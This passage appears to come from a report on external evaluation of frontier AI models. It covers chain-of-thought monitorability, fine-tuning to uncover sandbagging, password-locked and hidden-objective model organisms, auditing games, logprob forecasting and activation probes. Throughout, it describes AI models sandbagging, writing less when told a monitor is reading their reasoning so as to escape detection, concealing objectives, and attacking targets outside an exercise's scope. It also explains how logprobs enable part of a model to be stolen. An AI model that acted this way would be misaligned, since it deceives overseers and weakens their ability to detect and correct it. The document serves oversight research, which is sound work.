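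Supporters of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that the reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness requires the text to reflect the model's computation, while monitorability requires only that a monitor can use the text to predict the behaviour of interest. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a reader who knows that step can still follow it.

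Models are also less able to hide their reasoning on hard tasks. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. If this holds in general, a model could hide a simple decision but not an elaborate plan.

Evidence from late 2025 was encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scored reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models did well on difficult benchmarks, although the method measures default behaviour and was not designed for models that try to evade it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025)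 reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Measuring monitorability is itself difficult. In one type of OpenAI evaluation, researchers sample a model's answer to a problem 30 times with an intervention, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and 30 times without it. They measure the effect as the difference in how often the target behaviour occurs. If the hint raises the number of hinted wrong answers from 6 to 21, the monitor has a real effect to detect, but a rise from 6 to 7 could easily be chance.

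Guan and colleagues found that their earlier method had kept many such chance results. In a sandbagging test, it had shown monitorability falling late in a training run, when in fact the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was making ordinary mistakes. They now use some of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to measure how well the monitor did.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

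Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledges that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that monitorability was also significantly lower for a monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI had corrected its method in April, so the earlier statistical error probably doesn't explain the fall.

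When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection. Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, up from 16.1% for Sol.

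Astra can also do much more without a chain of thought. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the reply based on METR's clue experiment, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning can hide more. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal essential reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Sandbagging may well be one of these tasks, since getting a question wrong on purpose can take very little reasoning.

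OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increased control. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and it does not think changes to the model's architecture are the cause. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can repeat some of its internal computation before producing each token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

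None of this shows that Astra hides its reasoning without being asked, and its reasoning still exposed problems in outside tests. In a subset of AISI's simulated hacking runs, chosen because they were more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its chain of thought every time. It often then attacked targets outside those limits, so overlooking the question of scope can't explain the attacks.

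### How far to trust a clean trace

For a single transcript, the chance of catching a problem by reading the reasoning is roughly:

**d = v × m**

Here v is the probability that the model writes the problem down, and m is the probability that the reader then notices it. Testers can estimate m by planting examples, as METR did when it found that its monitor caught 79% of them. They have no comparable way to estimate v for a model that is hiding something of its own accord. With m at 79%, d is 79% if v is 100%, but only about 8% if v is 10%.

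Reading more transcripts can make up for a low v only if the omissions are random. With a d of 8%, a tester who read 51 transcripts from a model that sandbagged in all of them would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once. If the model leaves out the same thing every time, v is zero and reading more transcripts won't help.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol has this limitation. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but awareness of being evaluated also appeared more than three times as often in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness stated in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the result doesn't rule out awareness that Astra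 never put into words.

METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models show far less of this behaviour, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to evade detection. METR believes a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot check whether they have, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

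## Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access lets testers look for a hidden ability without relying on what the model writes about itself. They train the model further on examples of good work and measure how much its score rises. A chain of thought, by contrast, can expose sandbagging only if the model writes its reasoning down.

### How a fine-tuning test works

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and a tester suspects that it could solve more. The test has five steps:

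1. Split the tasks into a training set and a scoring set, so that the model can't pass by memorising answers.
2. Collect demonstrations, which are complete, correct solutions to some of the training tasks. A specialist or a stronger model can write them.
3. Train the model on the demonstrations.
4. Run the scoring tasks again with the same prompts and tools as before.
5. Give the same training to a comparison model that isn't hiding anything, and compare the two gains.

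In the third step, the training software measures how unlikely the model finds each demonstration. For a solution of n tokens:

**loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)**

Each p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the solution, given the tokens before it. The software makes small changes to the weights that reduce the loss, which makes answers like the demonstrated one more likely.

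With prompting alone, a tester has to find an input that brings out a hidden ability. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, which changes how the model responds to inputs in general. It can expose a hidden ability because learning a skill usually takes far more training than learning when to use it. If a model has the skill but answers badly in tests, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it answer well, whereas a model without the skill would need much more training.

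With grey-box fine-tuning access, the tester supplies the examples and the company controls how training works. The company can offer this through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. A tester with white-box access can also choose the loss function, which defines what the training aims for. For example, the tester could penalise changes to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, which would help to isolate the effect on the skill being tested. With either kind of access, a set of demonstrations for a dangerous task would help an attacker if it leaked.

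### Models with a known hidden skill

Nobody knows the full ability of a frontier model, so testers can't check whether fine-tuning has recovered all of it. Researchers avoid this problem by building models with a hidden skill that they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They measured the models' true score with the password, then tried to reach that score by fine-tuning, without the password.

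On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their true ability, no matter how many examples were used. This matters for frontier models because it may be hard to find anyone who can demonstrate a skill at the model's level. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and argued that this result weakened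 the conclusions of such tests.

If testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning instead. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems at a time, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding but worked much less well in maths, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution to learn from. If a model solves 1 problem in 100, 640 attempts produce about six successes. If it solves 1 in 10,000, 640 attempts have a 94% chance of producing none.

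Password locks may be unrealistically easy to break. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). They found that prompting could still recover these models' hidden multiple-choice performance, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task.

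The design of these models is still changing. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a method recovers a skill from an easily unlocked model, this is better evidence that the skill was poorly hidden than that the method is strong. It adds separate training stages to make a hidden skill harder to recover by prompting and by fine-tuning. The early results are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can outperform prompting, but weak evidence that one demonstration would be enough for a frontier model.

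### The UK institute's auditing games

In the experiments above, the researchers already knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations split into two teams. The first team prepared five models, and the second had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tasks. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the second team.

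The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, they had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% if it was a sandbagger and at most 50% if it was harmless.

| Model | What it was | Testers' estimate before training access | Estimate after |
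|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating a smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right without training access and two with it, which is still worse than guessing. With training access, they gave both Maple and Oak 49%, which counted as right for Maple and wrong for Oak, so a small change in either estimate alone could have changed the second score.

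Cedar is the clearest example of what training access can add. The testers found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, and prompting raised its scores less than it raised the scores of some harmless models. After the first phase, they called it "the only model that should be deployed". They then trained it on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task from the evaluation. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and on each task they exceeded the level its password unlocked.

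The testers had no time to set up training on hacking challenges, so they trained Oak on other tasks and checked whether its hacking improved. It didn't, which misled them into being less suspicious. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one correct hacking transcript, and its score rose by 35 percentage points. The testers had the access they needed to catch Oak, but not the time to use it. They also never got round to training Yew.

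The game's results therefore partly support both sides of the argument about access and time. The testers did slightly better in the 80 hours with training access than in the 160 hours without it, though they began the second phase with what they had learned in the first. More hours would probably have improved their results further.

Removing refusals did not expose either sandbagging model. The testers trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero but lowered scores on most other tasks. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues, had unlocked models this way, often with training data much closer to the test questions. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag, so testers who have one may still need fine-tuning access.

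Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of testers and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate how often any method works. They also note that both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model and that the tasks had clear right answers. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might respond differently to training. It could perform well whenever it recognised training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, or avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning had none to reward.

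### Revealing a skill or teaching it

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13. The other 22 points can't have come from that hidden ability. Training may have taught Oak something, or brought out ability that it wasn't deliberately hiding.

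Harmless models improved too. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. The testers also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation, which tends to inflate gains by chance.

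Testers can limit this problem by using very few examples. An example a page or two long can't teach a model virology, so if the model then answers hundreds of new virology questions much better, it must have known most of the material already. The noughts and crosses result shows that this reasoning fails when one example contains the answer to every test question, so testers need to check that the test questions differ enough from the examples.

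Training on unrelated text is a stricter check. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) included a version of fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles instead of papers on dangerous biology. If a suppressed skill returns after this training, the text probably didn't teach it. But a negative result is less informative, since Oak did not improve at hacking when the testers trained it on other subjects.

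A comparison model helps to separate hidden ability from ordinary learning:

**hidden ability ≈ gain in the suspect model − gain in the comparison model**

If the suspect model rises from 30% to 65% and a similar, trusted model rises from 30% to 40%, about 25 of the 35 points remain unexplained. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the two models match. Taylor and colleagues gave the testers a small trusted model, and one demonstration raised its score by 10 points on some reasoning tasks. A larger model might have learned a different amount from the same example. The best available comparison for the world's most capable model may be an older, weaker one.

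How much it matters why fine-tuning raised a model's score depends on the purpose of the test. To conclude that the model was sandbagging, testers have to rule out ordinary learning. A company that only wants a cautious estimate of what its model could do can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend a similar approach for now, in which developers train on the evaluation tasks to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

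### What tampering reveals about untried prompts

Fine-tuning can also help testers estimate what people might get out of a model with prompts that nobody has tried yet. Che and colleagues examined this with 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They had trained 64 of these to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, using eight methods. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of attack that change only the prompt and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or activations.

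Representation rerouting, one of the suppression methods, lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK institute then tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. These results suggest that a model that resists fine-tuning attacks is likely to resist new prompt attacks too. A model that fails under fine-tuning may still resist prompt attacks, however, because fine-tuning often recovers more than any prompt can.

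Milder tampering was better at showing which models were most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to recover more from the models that prompt attacks also defeated, although the relationship was weaker for the UK institute's attacks. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the worst result from prompt attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 if all four used prompts and 0.83 if some involved tampering. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

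Tampering also took little training or data. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples to recover over 30 percentage points from every suppression method that left the model usable. For some methods, a single step recovered most of that. But all these models came from one small base model, and frontier models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since brought together tampering attacks and defences in a common set of tests, which should make it easier to check how far the findings generalise.

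### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI planned to release the weights of gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and the developer can't withdraw the weights after release. Testing only the released version would have revealed little about what the model could do after attackers fine-tuned it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another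 on hacking challenges.

On long written questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored about zero because it refused to answer. After training, the biology version beat the human expert baseline of 20%. Most of the overall gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browser access. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

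The hacking version barely improved on the original model, even though OpenAI trained it on 264 challenges. Its gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and it solved none of the larger simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Many of the hacking version's failures came from poor time management or trouble with tools. For the teaching problem, this result shows that even well-funded training doesn't automatically give a model a new skill.

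OpenAI compared the trained versions with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest, and the hacking version never outscored o3. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

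The true ceiling could be higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, their agent software was simple, and further pretraining on biology might have helped. In the terms used earlier, the test probably had a much higher d than a test of the released version, but how high is unknown.

OpenAI says the fine-tuning took so many resources that it invited outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. The review lasted several weeks, and the reviewers saw records of the model's test runs and details of the training. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. An appendix to the OpenAI model card lists the ones the company adopted.

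Reviewers who know enough about fine-tuning can spot a weak method this way without access to the model. But they depend on the records the company gives them and can't test a suspicion with their own training run. OpenAI also limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This excluded an improvement that needed two months of data collection, even if it might have changed the result substantially.

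### When fine-tuning matters for a closed model

Customers of a closed model usually can't change its weights. If testers have to fine-tune such a model on thousands of expert examples to make it dangerous, their score mostly reflects what the model could learn rather than what customers could get from it by prompting. A company could fairly object to a release decision based on that score.

A fine-tuning result is much more relevant if a handful of examples is enough to bring out the skill, because the skill is then probably already in the model and a future jailbreak might bring it out too. A sandbagging model might also start using the skill after release, when its inputs no longer look like tests. A score that depends on heavy training still matters if someone steals the weights or the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers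 could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

It is hard to find a public case of a company letting an outside tester fine-tune a closed frontier model before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3, including the UK and US institutes, METR and Apollo Research, had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it reported no unrestricted fine-tuning. The accounts of outside tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in 2026, including those in Astra's system card, do not mention fine-tuning by the testers. Some testers may have had fine-tuning access under unpublished terms.

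Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through commercial services. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples. But these services are normally available only after a model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

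## Token probabilities and activations

A company that won't let outsiders fine-tune its model can still let them see the model's token probabilities and activations. Token probabilities help testers find outputs too rare to turn up in a short test. Activations may contain signs of things that don't appear in the model's output, such as an internal representation that it is probably being tested.

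### From one token to a whole answer

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, favoring more likely tokens. A token's log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of its probability given all the text before it. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. Reversing the sign of that sum gives the fine-tuning loss.

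If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1, their natural logarithms add up to about −9.21, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the whole answer. A tester with logprobs can get this figure by running the prompt and answer through the model together in a single pass, even if the model never writes that answer during the test.

A tester without logprobs has to sample answers and wait for it to appear. The number of samples that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

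**n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000**

If a model gives a particular answer to a prompt about once in 10,000 samples, a test with 1,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time. If users sent the same prompt a million times after release, the model would give that answer about 100 times. A test with 30,000 samples would contain only about three examples, which is too few for a reliable estimate of the rate. The tester would need about 250,000 samples to get the standard error down to a fifth of the true rate.

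The single-pass figure covers only one exact wording. If a model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, it will give them about once in every 1,000 answers. A tester who scores only one of those wordings will get a figure of one in a million. The probability of a single string is therefore a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

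Reasoning models add another difficulty, because the probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought that comes before it:

**P(answer) = sum over all chains of P(chain) × P(answer given that chain)**

Suppose a model decides to comply with a dangerous request in 1% of its chains of thought, and that the harmful answer has a probability of 50% after those chains and practically zero after the rest. The true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, but a tester who scores the answer after one typical chain will get a figure close to zero. The tester would have to sample about 300 chains to have a 95% chance of including one that complies, so logprobs remove only part of the sampling work.

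### Forecasting what a larger deployment will produce

Testers usually try hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used output probabilities to estimate how a model would behave across many more prompts than they had tested.

Researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each question, they measured the probability that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer, or an important keyword in it. Nearly all of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest probability in a set of questions tends to grow with the size of the set. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the negative logarithm of the top probability by roughly the same factor.

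For example, suppose that the top 1% of questions reach a probability of at least 1 in a million and the top 0.1% reach at least 1 in 100,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 13.8 to 11.5, which is 0.83 times its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor at each further step, the top 0.01% will reach about 1 in 15,000 and the top 0.001% about 1 in 3,000. A tester can therefore use a test of only 1,000 questions to estimate the probability for the worst question in about 100,000.

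Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the misuse risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous question were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

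The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which an attacker who adapts to the model's replies will not do. They also depend on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unusual sample can distort them. But logprobs take far less computation than repeated sampling. Computing them for one chosen answer to each of 900 questions takes 900 passes, whereas sampling 30,000 answers to each question would mean generating 27 million answers.

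### What logprobs give away

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold logprobs, which can reveal part of a model's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains how. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for every token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

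The vocabulary is usually much larger than h, the width of the model. Since each list of scores is computed from only h numbers, the lists can vary in only h independent directions. An outsider who collects more than h complete lists can find h by counting those directions. They can also recover the final matrix from the lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Commercial interfaces have typically returned logprobs for only the few most likely tokens. Some also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which an attacker can use to bring other tokens into the list one after another. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also considers interfaces that hide logprobs but still let users adjust scores, so hiding logprobs may not be enough to prevent such an attack.

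The attack reveals only the model's width and final layer. This is a good reason to withhold full logprobs from anonymous customers, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a few testers who work under contract with a query limit. A company could also add up each string's logprobs on its own servers and return only the total, which would be enough for the 1-in-10,000 example and would reveal far less per query.

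### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A probe is a small program that looks for a particular concept in these activations. To build a simple one, researchers record the activations on prompts that mention a test and on similar prompts that don't, then subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, v, that they can compare with the activation h from any new text:

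**probe score = v · h**

A high score means that the new activation resembles those from the prompts about tests. It doesn't prove that the model is using the information, because a model can represent a concept that has no effect on its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, warns researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

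Steering checks for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs:

**steered activation = h + αv**

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If suppressing the concept of a test makes the model behave worse, some of its good behaviour probably depended on that concept. But steering in any direction can disturb a model, so researchers also need to steer in random directions as a control. Probing requires permission to read activations, while steering also requires permission to change them.

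Probes detect only what researchers thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder can suggest things they hadn't considered, because it translates activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

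The descriptions are readable but unreliable. They sometimes contain quotations or names that don't appear in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more accurate than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. They could check accuracy only for claims about the text, and nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes.

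### What Anthropic's percentages count

The best-known result from these methods comes from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model showed evaluation awareness in 6.5% of turns according to its activations and in 0.8% according to its writing. According to the model's system card, Anthropic ran automated audits, in which the model responded to simulated scenarios, and removed the transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then checked each remaining turn for signs of awareness, using an activation verbaliser (the half of the autoencoder that writes descriptions) for the activations and a separate grader for the writing.

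The analysis found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the system card, breaks down the last group: 6.5% of all turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the writing and 0.3% in both. The well-known figures of 6.5% and 0.8% leave out the turns that showed awareness in both. With those turns included, awareness appeared in the activations in 6.8% of turns and in the writing in 1.1%, a ratio of about six to one rather than eight to one.

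The breakdown also suggests that the verbaliser misses much of the model's test awareness. In 1.1% of turns, the model wrote that it might be in a test, but the verbaliser detected awareness in only about 27% of those turns (0.3 percentage points). One likely reason is that Anthropic read the activations only at a single token just before each reply began, which would miss any suspicion that arose while the model was writing.

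The rate also depends on whether turns, conversations or investigations are counted. Unwritten awareness of being tested appeared in 6.5% of turns, about 29% of separate conversations and a majority of full investigations, some of which ended with open discussion of the test. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's real coding work and found signs of this awareness in the activations of only seven.

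In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a figure of 16%, which Apollo Research and others have cited alongside the 6.5%. It comes from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic counted it differently:

| Figure | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Mythos Preview | Turns in simulated audits with signs in the activations but not in the writing |
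| About 29% | Mythos Preview | Conversations in those audits with at least one such turn |
| 16% | Opus 4.6 | Transcripts from a test of destructive coding in which at least one of 50 sampled tokens showed signs |
| 26% | Opus 4.6 | Problems from a standard coding benchmark, counted in the same way |

The difference between 6.5% and 16% is therefore not evidence that awareness rose. Counting a whole transcript as aware because one token in 50 gives a positive reading can also turn a low rate per token into a high rate per transcript. If each token had an independent 0.35% chance of a positive reading, 16% of transcripts would contain at least one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the counting rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

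Those comparisons are more convincing. The same method gave a rate of less than 1% on real conversations from Claude's website. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, although several of the differences could have been due to chance. Measured awareness also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

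Whether this awareness changes behaviour matters more for release decisions. Anthropic suppressed the awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 on that measure. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

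This is reassuring, but only an organisation that can steer the model can run the experiment. Apollo Research argues that a company that uses steering to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests should give outside evaluators an equivalent capability. It notes that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators already includes activations and token scores where appropriate.

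### The hidden-objective auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, investigators had to discover that the model's objective was to satisfy the supposed biases of reward models.

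Four teams took part, and three succeeded. According to *When AI Snitches*, an account of the game by the software vendor Maxim AI, the winners had full access to the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only query the model through an interface. The winners used several methods, including direct attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its activations, but all three succeeded by finding the fabricated documents in the training data.

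The result is only weak evidence that access determines depth, because just one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted one. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed.

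Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game without remembering the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading activations and searching the training data were both key to winning.

However, the tools for reading activations were partly another way to search the training data. They relied on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that researchers can label, such as "chocolate in recipes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the fabricated documents and failed when it didn't. An outside tester who received activations but no training data would probably have gained little from the autoencoder.

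Anthropic used the game again in 2026, this time with natural language autoencoders trained only on generic text. Agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for reading activations. This is much better evidence that access to internals can help without the training data, though the agents still usually lost.

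Training data was still very useful. Agents did better when they could search only the early training text, which contained the fabricated documents, than when they could search everything. With all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. With only the early text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

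Testers would also find it hard to build such a tool in a short testing window. Anthropic started the autoencoder from a copy of the model under investigation, which an outsider without the weights can't do. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model much smaller than today's leading ones, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The choice of layer also mattered, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the objective behind them. Access to activations is therefore far more useful if the company also provides tools already built and tested.

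### Do internal methods beat good black-box work?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

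With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from black-box tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The agent chooses the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the first three rows used a second AI model to write many varied inputs. Without that help, the same three kinds of access did no better than ordinary chat. The agent rarely used them well, and in two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

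White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points. Steering for honesty did worst because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

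Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. One model hard-coded the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A human specialist, or a more capable agent than the Claude Haiku 4.5 that Sheshadri and colleagues used, might have followed up on those features.

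These results support the objection that internal methods are too immature to justify the risk of sharing a model's internals. Barez and colleagues also write that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. A company could reasonably conclude that outside testers would gain more from better black-box tools than from access to activations.

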